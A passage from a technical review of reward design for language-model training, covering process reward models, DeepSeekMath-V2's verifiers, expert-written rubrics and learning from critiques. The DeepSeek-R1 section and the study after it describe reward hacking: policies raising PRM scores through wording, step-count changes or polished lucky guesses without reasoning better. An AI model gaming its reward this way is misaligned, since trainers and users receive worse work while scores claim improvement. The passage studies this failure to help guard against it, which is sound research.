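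OpenAI mostly gave the labelers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each. OpenAI estimated from a simulation that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. Because of this selection, only 14% of the marked solutions ended in a correct answer. Most of PRM800K therefore shows where bad solutions go wrong, and relatively little of it covers bad reasoning behind right answers.

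To test the PRM, the team had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. The PRM chose one solution per problem, and 78.2% of those had the right answer. It beat both an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

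People often cite this result as evidence for process supervision in reinforcement learning, but Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the generator that way. In their test, the ORM and the PRM had to predict which answers were right without a reference answer, and the PRM did so more accurately. RLVR has a reference answer for every training problem, so a PRM would have to improve on checking against that answer, which is harder than improving on a model's prediction of the result. The test also scored only final answers, so it can't show whether the PRM picked solutions with better reasoning.

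The two large reward models were hard to compare because they had trained on different solutions, so a smaller experiment in the same paper used one set of solutions, written by a small model. The team labeled this set in three ways: with the answer key, with the large PRM's label for each whole solution, and with its label for each step. Small reward models trained on the PRM's whole-solution labels were better at choosing correct solutions than those trained on the answer key, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to the PRM's better handling of solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Models trained on the step labels did best at every amount of data.

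The gain from replacing the key with the PRM's verdicts comes from information about quality that the key lacks. Step marks add a further gain by showing where a solution fails. Both gains depend on marks from a model, which OpenAI used because human labels cost too much, so the size of each gain with human annotators is unknown.

### Can final results replace step marks?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, question whether step marks are necessary in principle. They compare learning from the reward for every step of a solution with learning from only the total, and prove that, under certain conditions, learning from totals needs no more data, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

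Their method looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded totals, then trains on them as if someone had marked each step. Suppose a proof has two parts, and each part has a good version worth 1 point and a bad version worth 0. The four possible proofs get totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and these are enough to show which version of each part is better. The method could still overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, so that the totals fit. If many different paths pass through the same intermediate state, each step appears alongside many others, and these errors can't cancel in every total.

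The theorem limits how far the reconstructed rewards can misjudge a new policy $\pi$:

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the same average under the reconstructed step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps and $n$ the number of recorded solutions. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step from a given state and how often the recorded solutions do.

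For expert feedback, the most important condition is that the total reward must equal the sum of the step rewards. The face-mask solution violates this condition because the annotator marks a step as wrong, but the solution still earns full reward under the answer key. Jia and colleagues compare a detailed and a summary version of the same judgement, whereas an annotator's marks and an answer key measure different things.

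Coverage is also a problem. In a language model that adds tokens to a text, the state is everything written so far, so only one path leads to each state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that $C$ then becomes a ratio of probabilities for whole solutions. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of ten steps, that ratio is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The amount of data the bound requires grows in proportion to this ratio and to $H^3$, which is 1,000 for ten steps. The theorem also assumes a fixed set of recorded solutions and does not cover the case where the policy produces new ones during training, as in GRPO.

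The result therefore weakens the argument that step marks help because a reward at the end is too sparse to learn from, but it doesn't affect the argument that they catch faults that don't show in the final answer.

Developers can also produce step marks directly from final answers. *Athena* (2025) describes Math-Shepherd's method, in which a model completes the solution many times from a step. The step's mark is the share of completions that reach the right answer. Jia and colleagues prove that this share can be a bad reward, and construct a case in which maximizing it gives a policy far from the best one. The change in the share is a safe alternative. If 40% of completions succeed before a step and 70% after it, the step's reward is 0.3.

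These marks are cheap, but they all derive from the answer key. Nearly every continuation of "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" will give the correct answer, 12, so the step gets a high mark. The method can find mistakes that lead to wrong answers, but it misses mistakes like this one, which an annotator would catch. Some developers instead ask a language model to judge the reasoning, sometimes with what *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls process-level rubrics.

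Recent projects mostly use people to check automatic marks. For *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers checked 450 step labels and corrected 46, about 10%. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, took its marks from QwQ-32B. The research team marked 50 solutions by the same criteria and agreed with 84% of the model's marks. Agreement depended heavily on the kind of step. In a comparison with a frontier model, kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were marked on whether they added anything new and useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of that sample, so the 0.12 is imprecise.

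### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without them

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models (PRMs) among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct, since a model's marks may be poor and human marks don't scale. Third, a learned reward leads to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without getting better, and retraining the PRM takes extra computation. The paper accepts that PRMs are good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results, but considers the advantage too small for large-scale reinforcement learning.

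PRM800K contains human marks on the steps of 75,000 solutions. R1-Zero produced 5.3 million rollouts in training, so marking 75,000 of them would cover about 1.4%.

Other researchers have since measured the hacking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a policy trained with GRPO against a PRM lost 43% of its gain in reward when its responses were rephrased, so much of the gain came from wording. In another, where a PRM's score was the reward for the whole solution, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. One of the exploited PRMs had already withstood deliberate attacks, which suggests that passing such a test doesn't make a PRM safe to train against.

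The formula for combining step scores can give the policy an incentive to change the number of steps. Multiplying the scores favors fewer, longer steps. Five steps with a probability of 0.95 each have a product of 0.77, but if the policy writes the same argument as one long step and the PRM also gives that 0.95, the score rises to 0.95. Adding the scores favors more steps, because every extra true statement earns more reward. Such statements can barely advance the argument. In an early phase of Lightman and colleagues' work, labelers graded several options for each next step and the solution continued from an acceptable one, but it often got stuck in a long series of reasonable statements that made very slow progress.

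An answer key catches that failure, so it makes more sense to add a PRM to the key than to replace the key with one. If a rollout receives its PRM score only when the final answer is right, the policy can't gain reward from solutions that never reach the right answer. It could still learn to phrase a lucky guess so that the PRM scores it highly.

### Experts as graders of proofs

*DeepSeek-R1* left written proofs out of training. Ten months later, DeepSeek used expert grades to train a model to write such proofs. They have no checker, so there is no verdict $V$ to compare the grades with, and everything the expert reveals about quality is extra information.

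Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for a proof and had a model write candidate proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with minor errors or omitted details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek then trained a language model, the verifier, to list the flaws in a proof and predict the expert's score. If the verifier used the required format, its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ is its score and $s$ is the expert's.

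Under this reward, a verifier that gave a flawed proof the right score could invent the flaws and still get full reward. The experts therefore also graded the verifier's analyses, and DeepSeek trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades to check whether the alleged flaws were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised the average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

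The verifier then supplied the reward for the policy, which had to write a proof and an assessment of it:

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\, m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the policy's score for its own proof, and $m$ is the grade for the policy's self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the flaws and 0 if it gives the proof full marks.

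This design avoids some of the problems that had discouraged DeepSeek from using PRMs. Experts score whole proofs, so nobody has to define a step, although the verifier still has to identify what is wrong. DeepSeek did retrain the verifier in every round, even though *DeepSeek-R1* had listed the resources needed for retraining as a drawback of PRMs.

The experts' share of the grading shrank as training went on. Judging whether an alleged flaw is real is easier than finding one, so DeepSeek first had the verifier produce several analyses of each proof for people to review. It then automated the review:

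1. The verifier analyzes each new proof several times.
2. For every analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score survive the vote, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

This procedure replaced human labels completely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts in quality checks. The procedure fails when every analysis misses a flaw, because the proof then gets full marks. Kohli's nine different judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes, and repeated analyses by a single model may well be even less independent.

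Experts also graded the final proofs, and judged that the finished model had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results took a great deal of computation, with 64 initial proofs per problem, 64 analyses of each and up to 16 rounds of revision. They are good evidence that a reward built on expert scores can train a strong proof writer, because the experts' final grades were not the reward used in training. But Shao and colleagues compare the finished model with other companies' models, which doesn't isolate what the experts contributed. A language model prompted with the same grading rules, without any expert scores, might have been a good enough initial verifier.

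Models still seem to have trouble grading proofs on their own. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares models' verdicts on advanced proofs with experts' annotations, and gives credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if the model also identifies the flaw. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did this for 55.8% of flawed proofs. The open model gpt-oss-120b recognized over 95% of valid proofs but only 32.0% of flawed ones, so it would be far too lenient as a grader.

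A reward uses only the verifier's verdict. When *AdvancedMathBench* scores only the verdict and ignores the reasons, the models' average success on flawed proofs is 12.3 points higher, because it then counts proofs that a model rejected for a wrong or incomplete reason. DeepSeek's pooling of many analyses should also catch more flaws than a single reading. But a verifier that can't locate the error in a proof gives the policy little help in fixing it, and may stop catching flawed proofs once the policy starts writing different ones.

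## Rubrics written by experts

DeepSeek's experts graded proofs one at a time. Experts who write a rubric instead state their criteria once, and an LLM judge applies them to every rollout. The policy doesn't benefit from anything the experts leave out or the judge misreads.

### From an expert's opinion to a score

Experts often recognize good work more easily than they can define it, so a rubric can start from graded examples. Bansal and colleagues, whose model rewrites questions as search queries, gave subject-matter experts about 100 pairs of a question and a rewrite. The pairs differed in whether the rewrite changed the question or copied it, and in whether searching with it found the answer. For each pair, the expert saw the known answer and the retrieved passages, and graded how well the passages answered the question as 0, 1 or 2. The expert then explained the grade in terms of four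 properties of the rewrite, which became the rubric's criteria.

The team put the criteria into a prompt for an LLM judge, which gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion. For example, the judge might score "iPhone release date" as a rewrite of the question "when did the first iphone come out".

| Criterion | What earns full marks | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent fidelity | Asks for the same information as the question | 0.35 | 1 |
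| Entity grounding | Names the people, places, dates or terms that the answer depends on | 0.25 | 2 |
| Specificity | Adds terms that single out the right passage, without padding | 0.25 | 1 |
| Well-formedness | Is one clean line with no chatter | 0.15 | 2 |

A program halves the points, multiplies them by weights based on the experts' priorities and adds up the results. This rewrite loses points for dropping "first" and scores 0.70.

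Before training, the team compared the judge's scores with the experts' grades. These grades came from the same 100 pairs that supplied the criteria, though the paper calls them held out. The comparison therefore couldn't reveal faults that appear only on new questions. The paper doesn't report how closely the scores and grades agreed, or how many experts took part.

Chen and colleagues call a rubric analytic if it scores each criterion on a scale, and atomic if it consists of yes-or-no criteria. HealthBench's rubrics are atomic. A yes-or-no criterion leaves the judge less to interpret, but it gives no credit to a response that nearly meets it.

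Some criteria describe faults and subtract points. Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, divide the total by the positive weights only:

$$E = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

As before, $c_j$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $j$ and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for advising a patient to go to hospital and 3 for explaining why, and subtracts 4 for suggesting a dangerous home remedy. An answer with the hospital advice and the remedy, but without explaining why the patient should go, scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. Gunjal and colleagues avoid negative weights by rewording each fault as something the answer should avoid.

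GRPO cancels this division if the rubric is the only reward, because every rollout for a prompt has the same denominator and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards. The division matters when the trainer adds the rubric score to another reward, because the two need comparable scales.

The judge can also combine the criteria itself. In this method, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, it sees all the criteria with labels such as "essential" or "optional" and returns one score from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than a weighted sum, but a trainer can't trace a low score to a particular criterion. Experts may not need to spend much time on precise weights. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained with model-written rubrics scored 37.2% with the importance labels and 38.8% without them. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered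 the score to 34.9%, so the breadth of the rubric seemed to matter more than the labels.

One of their medical examples shows what a rubric can include that an answer key can't. A patient has severely acidic blood, and the standard formula gives a total bicarbonate dose of 780 milliequivalents. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula and 5 for recommending only about 150 milliequivalents in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. It also gives 4 points for explaining the smaller dose. An answer key with the number 150 would reward a lucky guess.

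The judge still has to apply the criteria correctly. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 mini's verdicts with experts' on more than 3,400 response-criterion pairs and found agreement (kappa) of 0.58. On a subset of 367 criteria, agreement with the experts was 0.46 for the model and 0.28 for people without the relevant expertise. Hiring non-experts to apply an expert's rubric may therefore be worse than using a model.

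### Two ways to add a rubric to a checker

If a task already has a checker, the trainer has to combine its verdict $V$ with the rubric score $E$. One option is a weighted average:

$$R = aV + (1-a)E$$

The other is to count $E$ only for outputs that pass:

$$R = V\,[\,a + (1-a)E\,]$$

With this gated reward, a failing output gets 0 and a passing one gets at least $a$.

This example reuses the sum of the first 100 odd numbers and rollouts A, B and C. Rollout F replaces D. It correctly forms 50 pairs of 200 but writes their total as 1,000. The answer key already covers the sum, so the teacher's rubric includes only its other two criteria, 100 terms (2 points) and a valid reason (3 points). The table uses $a = 0.4$ and gives each rollout's GRPO advantage in brackets.

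| Rollout | $V$ | $E$ | Answer key alone | Weighted average | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: sound pairing | 1 | 1.0 | 1 (+0.58) | 1.00 (+1.57) | 1.00 (+1.35) |
| B: guess from a pattern | 1 | 0.4 | 1 (+0.58) | 0.64 (−0.09) | 0.64 (+0.36) |
| C: two errors cancel | 1 | 0.0 | 1 (+0.58) | 0.40 (−1.20) | 0.40 (−0.30) |
| F: sound pairing, wrong total | 0 | 1.0 | 0 (−1.73) | 0.60 (−0.28) | 0.00 (−1.40) |

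The answer key and the gated reward both rank C above F. The weighted average ranks F above C and turns B's advantage slightly negative. A trainer who wants a method that works on the next problem should prefer F to C, since F has one arithmetic error, but someone who needs the sum today can't use F.

Under the weighted average, a failing output outranks a passing one if its rubric score is higher by more than $a/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.4$, that threshold is 0.67, so F outranks C but not B. With $a$ above 0.5, the threshold is more than 1, so no failing output can outrank a passing one.

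When every rollout in a group passes, the two rewards are identical. When every rollout fails, the gated reward gives no gradient, while the weighted average ranks the failures by their rubric scores. That ranking is useful if the rubric can distinguish near misses from other failures. But if the judge gives high scores too easily, the policy can get reward for polished outputs that never succeed.

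Raising $a$ doesn't prevent this. In a group where every rollout fails, the weighted average is $(1-a)E$, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the factor $1-a$. The advantages are then the same as if the rubric were the only reward, even if its weight is 1%. The same happens when every rollout passes. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so a rubric with a small weight would have little influence.

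If the checker's tests reject many good outputs, as OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, an expert's favorable ratings of those outputs don't count toward the gated reward. The gated reward is safer when the checker rarely rejects good work and the judge is weaker than the checker.

Researchers have mostly used rubrics on tasks whose answers a program can't check. Chen and colleagues describe rubrics as filling the gap that verifiable rewards left in open-ended work. Ding and colleagues mention an exception, a project by Sheng and colleagues (2026) that uses rubrics to supplement answers a program can check. In that project, a trained generator rather than an expert writes the criteria.

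Rubric training can also affect performance on verifiable tasks that its data hardly covers. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write roughly 102,000 questions with rubrics, and only 2.5% of the questions concerned mathematics or coding. A model trained on this data scored 87.0% on the math word problems in GSM8K, compared with 84.9% for one trained with binary rewards. The gain of 2.1 percentage points is small, and no expert wrote any of the criteria.

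### Adding an expert rubric to a retrieval score

Vanguard's experiment is unusual because it combines an automatic check with an expert-derived rubric on the same outputs. Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to rewrite questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. They trained on 79,000 questions and tested on 9,000. They kept the retrieval system and the model that writes the final answer fixed, so only the rewriter could improve.

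The automatic reward is a graded score, computed by a program that looks for a known correct answer in the top passages. A passage at rank $r$ that contains the answer earns a credit of $1/\log_2(r+1)$. The program divides the sum of these credits by 2.13, the most that the top three passages can earn, and caps the result at 1. If only one passage contains the answer, the score is 0.47 at rank 1 and 0.23 at rank 3. The program then multiplies this score by two factors. One shrinks when the rewrite drops words from the question, and the other shrinks when the rewrite contains chatter or badly joined words. The automatic reward therefore already includes crude versions of some of the experts' criteria.

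The full reward is the weighted average above, with this score as $V$ and the rubric score as $E$. Recall@3 is the share of test questions with a correct answer in at least one of the top three passages. The last column gives the share of groups that have a gradient because their rewards vary.

| Reward in training | Recall@3 | Groups with a gradient |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting (original question) | 71.91% | – |
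| No training (prompted rewriting) | 67.90% | – |
| Hit or miss | 67.96% | 6.5% |
| Retrieval score in steps | 68.54% | 17.5% |
| Dense automatic reward | 71.94% | 41.4% |
| With rubric, $a = 0.85$ | 74.00% | 44.6% |
| With rubric, $a = 0.70$ | 73.62% | 43.9% |
| With rubric, $a = 0.55$ | 73.92% | 44.1% |

The rubric adds between 1.7 and 2.1 percentage points over the dense automatic reward, which is the useful comparison. The abstract reports an improvement of "up to 6%", which is the difference in percentage points between the best run and the hit-or-miss reward. That isn't a fair measure of what the rubric adds, because the dense runs also resampled groups without variation and the hit-or-miss run did not. About 4 of the 6 points only bring the policy back to where it would have been if it had left the questions alone.

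More frequent gradients don't explain that gain, which probably came mostly from the criteria themselves. The share of groups with a gradient rose only from 41% to about 44%. The step from 17.5% to 41.4% raised Recall@3 by 3.4 points, so at that rate another 3-point rise would add only about half a point. However, the team measured these shares on the untrained rewriter and counted even slight variation.

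Suppose the target quality $Q$ is whether the answer is in the top three passages, which is what Recall@3 measures. When the reward looks at three passages, the automatic score $V$ is above 0 exactly when the answer is there, so $V$ determines $Q$ and $I(Q;E \mid V)$ is 0. The rubric then gave the trainer no new information about whether a rewrite had succeeded, so it is surprising that adding it made success more common.

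This is likely because the rubric helps show the model how to succeed. Whether one rewrite finds the answer depends partly on chance, such as how a Wikipedia author phrased a sentence. Naming the right entity helps on most questions, and the judge rewards it even in a rollout where it didn't work.

A second test supports this explanation. The team trained policies on the top ten passages and tested them on the top three. With the automatic reward alone, Recall@3 was 68.98%, worse than leaving the questions unchanged. With the rubric, it was about 73.6% at all three weights. The rubric grades the query itself, so its score doesn't depend on how many passages the reward counts.

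### Did the experts make the difference?

Bansal and colleagues compared rewards with and without a rubric, but they did not compare an expert's rubric with anyone else's. Their appendix describes the four criteria as a "domain-general distillation" for the pilot, which a specialist field would replace with its own criteria. A language model prompted for ways to judge a search query might well produce the same four. The test questions were also about general knowledge, not finance.

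The judge might also have produced part of the gain, even without a rubric, because its evaluations draw on prior knowledge of what makes a good query.

An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that this is a serious possibility. They trained one small model four times on the same questions, each time with a different reward.

| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of 7 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
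| Judge with no rubric | 44.4 | 34.2 | 49.5 |
| Judge with one generic rubric | 46.0 | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Judge with a reference answer | 50.1 | 10.5 | 46.3 |
| Judge with a model-written rubric for each question | 41.5 | 54.9 | 52.7 |

On HealthBench, the rubrics written for each question did worst, behind even a judge with no rubric. They have the best average only because of IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a required length. Without IFEval, they average 52.3 and the generic rubric averages 52.8. Models wrote the rubrics for each question, so the experiment doesn't show that an expert's criteria would do as badly. It does show that a trainer can't credit an expert with the whole gain from an expert rubric without also testing the same judge without a rubric.

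Chance is a smaller concern. With 9,000 test questions, the difference between two Recall@3 figures has a standard error of at most about 0.7 points, so a gain of 1.7 to 2.1 points is unlikely to come from the choice of questions. The standard error doesn't cover variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run. However, the runs with the three rubric weights serve as rough repetitions, and their results are within 0.4 points of each other. With ten passages, all three rubric runs also beat the automatic reward, by about 2 points. But the automatic reward had only one run at each depth, so one unlucky run would inflate all three comparisons at that depth. Repeating that run several times would strengthen the result with the least extra training.

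Two language models that had no part in training, rather than people, rated the answers that the fixed answer-writing model produced from the retrieved passages. Both favored all the rubric-trained policies, but their average rating rose only from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about a tenth of a point on the ten-point scale they used. Human graders could tell whether anyone would notice this difference. They could also check whether a retrieved passage answers the question or only happens to contain the right date, since the automatic measure counts both as successes.

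### Physicians' criteria or a model's?

Physicians wrote a rubric for every HealthBench prompt, so the benchmark allows a direct test of who should write rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using either the physicians' rubrics or a model's. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 4,000 conversations, and their fixed "GoldenRubrics" are the physicians' rubrics. Each team then used physicians' rubrics to score its trained policies on 1,000 other conversations. Ding and colleagues tested on a harder set, so scores are comparable only between policies trained from the same model.

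| Model | Reward in training | Share of points on physicians' rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| | Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| | Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| | Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| | Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | No reinforcement learning | 23.8% |
| | Physicians' rubric | 27.8% |
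| | Model-written rubric that changes during training | 34.0% |
| | The same, anchored to physicians' rubrics | 36.6% |

Physicians' rubrics didn't produce the best results in either study, even though the test used rubrics of the same kind, which should have given them an advantage. In the first study, the difference between them and the best model-written rubrics is too small to mean much, because two runs that Gunjal and colleagues describe in nearly the same terms, both with rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, scored 35.9% and 37.2%.

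The best model-written rubrics also relied on reference answers written by experts, and without them the score fell to 32.0%. Rubrics written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%, which made up part of the difference. This suggests that an expert's answer was about as useful as an expert's criteria, and that both helped less when the model was stronger.

Those answers are less useful as examples to copy. A model trained to imitate them scored only 20.4%, and Tkachenko and colleagues found that HealthBench's human-written responses don't score highly on its rubrics. Perhaps the physicians who wrote the criteria asked for more than a physician would normally put in a reply. Physicians also disagree more than a fifth of the time about whether an answer meets a criterion, so no writer could satisfy every physician.

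The larger loss for physicians' rubrics in the study by Ding and colleagues has another possible explanation. A criterion that every rollout meets adds the same points to each, and GRPO subtracts them, so more of a fixed rubric stops having any effect as the policy improves. Ding and colleagues train a second model, the rubric generator, alongside the policy. The generator earns reward when its criteria distinguish between the policy's answers, cover different topics and lead to better answers when the policy revises its work. The anchored version beats the physicians' fixed rubrics but still depends on them, because it also earns reward for resembling them and uses them to score the revisions.

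So the comparison changes more than who wrote the rubric. The physicians wrote their criteria before training, while the generator kept adapting to the policy's latest answers. A physician could also adapt, given a fresh sample of rollouts every few hundred steps. The policy's reward was an average over several generated rubrics, which reduces noise but requires more verdicts from the judge. On a larger model, training took 60.5 hours instead of 33.9. Timing doesn't fully explain the generator's advantage, though, because a generator that Ding and colleagues froze at the start also beat the physicians' rubrics.

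The generated rubrics can subtract points for content they should reward. When one user asked for the urgent warning signs of a severe throat swelling, a rubric that the generator wrote during training subtracted 7 points for listing specific signs and 6 for clear instructions on when to seek emergency care. Dhole and Agichtein's examples contained the same kind of sign error. A physician would be unlikely to make such errors, though averaging over several rubrics may hide them in training.

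The version without expert input also did worse than the untrained model on other tests. On MT-Bench, a general test of conversation, its first-turn score was 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 before training. The policy trained on physicians' rubrics fell further, to 6.0, and only the anchored version kept its score. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment once, and some results look unstable. For example, one rival method scored 8.0% on HealthBench with the smaller model and 37.7% with the larger one.

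### Training on generated rubrics, testing on expert ones

*Rubricon* describes a way to write rubrics without training a generator, developed at the company Handshake AI. GPT-5.1 drafts five rubrics for a prompt, and a judge applies them to sample answers from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion $c$, the method calculates

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

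If 80% of the strong model's answers meet a criterion and 30% of the weak model's do, then $e(c)$ is 0.5. The method keeps the draft with the highest average and adds criteria for requirements that draft missed. It then removes criteria with $e(c)$ below −0.10 and any that an evasive answer could meet. For a question about a friend with a swollen throat after eating peanuts, one draft gave credit for not saying that the friend could safely stay at home, so even a blank answer would earn credit.

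Tkachenko and colleagues then tested whether these rubrics rank answers to the same prompt in the same order as experts' rubrics do, which is what matters for GRPO. Eight models answered each prompt, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores averaged 0.39 on HealthBench and 0.52 on tasks from finance and law. Both correlations are modest, even though the method was given a physician's example response for each HealthBench prompt and an expert's reasoning for each finance or law task. Showing experts' rubrics from other tasks to the generator didn't help, although similar examples had improved the rubrics in Dhole and Agichtein's study of a smaller model.

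Even so, training on the generated rubrics improved the score on physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 500 others. Its score rose from about 0.61 to 0.74, compared with 0.71 for a model trained on rubrics from the strongest rival method. The difference of 0.03 between the two methods had a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.04. It stayed about the same with two other judges, although the same answers scored 0.74 with one judge and 0.57 with another.

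The experiment doesn't include a score for a model trained on the physicians' own rubrics, so it can't show how much of the possible gain the generated rubrics captured. Tkachenko and colleagues trained on the physicians' rubrics only to choose the settings for the main runs.

In all three HealthBench studies, physicians' criteria defined success, regardless of who wrote the training rubrics. If a model writes both the reward and the test, neither will cover a fault that the model consistently overlooks. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve generated rubrics, and expect this to take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch. None of the three studies tested how much an expert's edits to the rubrics improve the policy.

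## Written feedback and examples from experts

Rubrics and scores turn an expert's opinion of an output into a number before the policy learns from it. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu et al., 2025) gives two comments that might both become a reward of 0.8: "The response is redundant but correct" and "The response is compact but has many typos". GRPO would treat the two outputs alike, although they have different faults.

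The teacher's critique of rollout C identifies the two wrong steps and explains how to repair them, while a score of 3 out of 10 would do neither. But to train on critiques, a developer has to convert them into rewards or use a different kind of update, and each method has a drawback.

### Comments turned into yes-or-no criteria

Wang and colleagues drew their yes-or-no criteria from a public dataset of about 80,000 answers, each with up to three comments of 50 to 250 words. More than 7,000 annotators wrote the comments, so they were a broad pool of people more than a panel of experts. A language model listed the criteria behind each comment, quoted the words that supported each criterion, and marked the criterion "yes", "no" or "partially".

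One annotator complained that some corrected code had no explanation at line 5, where "<=" had been changed to "<". The resulting criterion was "includes inline comments: no". This keeps the verdict and the quality the annotator cared about, but omits the line number and what the missing explanation should cover.

The team then dropped the 13.8% of criteria marked "partially" and kept only those that every other annotator of the same answer had also raised in similar terms. This cut 1.2 million criteria to about 100,000, mostly about general qualities such as clarity, accuracy and relevance. The filter removes criteria that reflect one person's preferences, but it would also remove a warning about a dangerous drug interaction that only one physician had noticed. Someone training a model with feedback from a few highly qualified experts might do better without the filter.

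Reward models trained on these criteria still beat Bradley-Terry models trained on a matched amount of preference data, so knowing the reason for a verdict seems to help, even when the reason is only a few words long. But this result compares the criteria only with preferences, so it doesn't show what the comments would add to a checker.

### Learning from a second attempt

In Song and colleagues' training method, the policy answers a prompt, receives the whole critique of its answer, and generates a second answer. Users rarely supply critiques, so the method aims to improve the first answer.

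Their first method, self-distillation, raises the probability of a good second answer given only the original prompt, so the policy learns to produce on its first try what it wrote after feedback. A second answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first answers. If one in eight first answers is right and every revision is right, each revision gets an advantage of 0.875. GRPO's usual comparison within the group would give each revision 0 because they all have the same reward, even though the critiques had worked every time. Self-distillation keeps only what the policy puts into its revision, so a correct suggestion that the policy can't carry out is lost.

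The second method, feedback modeling, also trains the policy to predict the critique of its own answer. This uses every word of the critique, including advice that the policy couldn't follow. However, learning to predict a criticism doesn't guarantee that the policy will avoid the fault.

The table gives first-answer results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the third column, the policy saw critiques during training but was not trained on either of the extra objectives.

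| Test | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, with critiques | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest Path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary Matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH-500 | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
| LitBench stories (1 to 10) | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

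The gains are very large on the puzzles, where test problems resemble the training problems, and small in mathematics. AIME has 30 problems, so three percentage points is about one problem.

In another test, the team replaced each critique with a sentence that indicated only whether the policy's answer was correct, which is all the information in the checker's verdict $V$. Self-distillation then did worse on both tasks tested (Knights and Knaves, and MATH-500). The critiques therefore gave the policy useful information that the verdict didn't.

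However, the critiques came from Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times the size of the policy, and no human expert wrote any of the text. Qwen could probably solve many of the problems itself, and its critiques may have included parts of the solutions. Comparing these results with those of a policy trained on Qwen's own solutions would show how much of the gain came from diagnosing the policy's errors.

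Luo and colleagues do without a reward altogether. They train the policy to produce an answer given both the prompt and the comment that the answer received. At test time, the user supplies the comment they would like to earn, such as "correct, efficient and compact". If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original policy, the trained policy approximates

$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; p(c \mid x, y)$$

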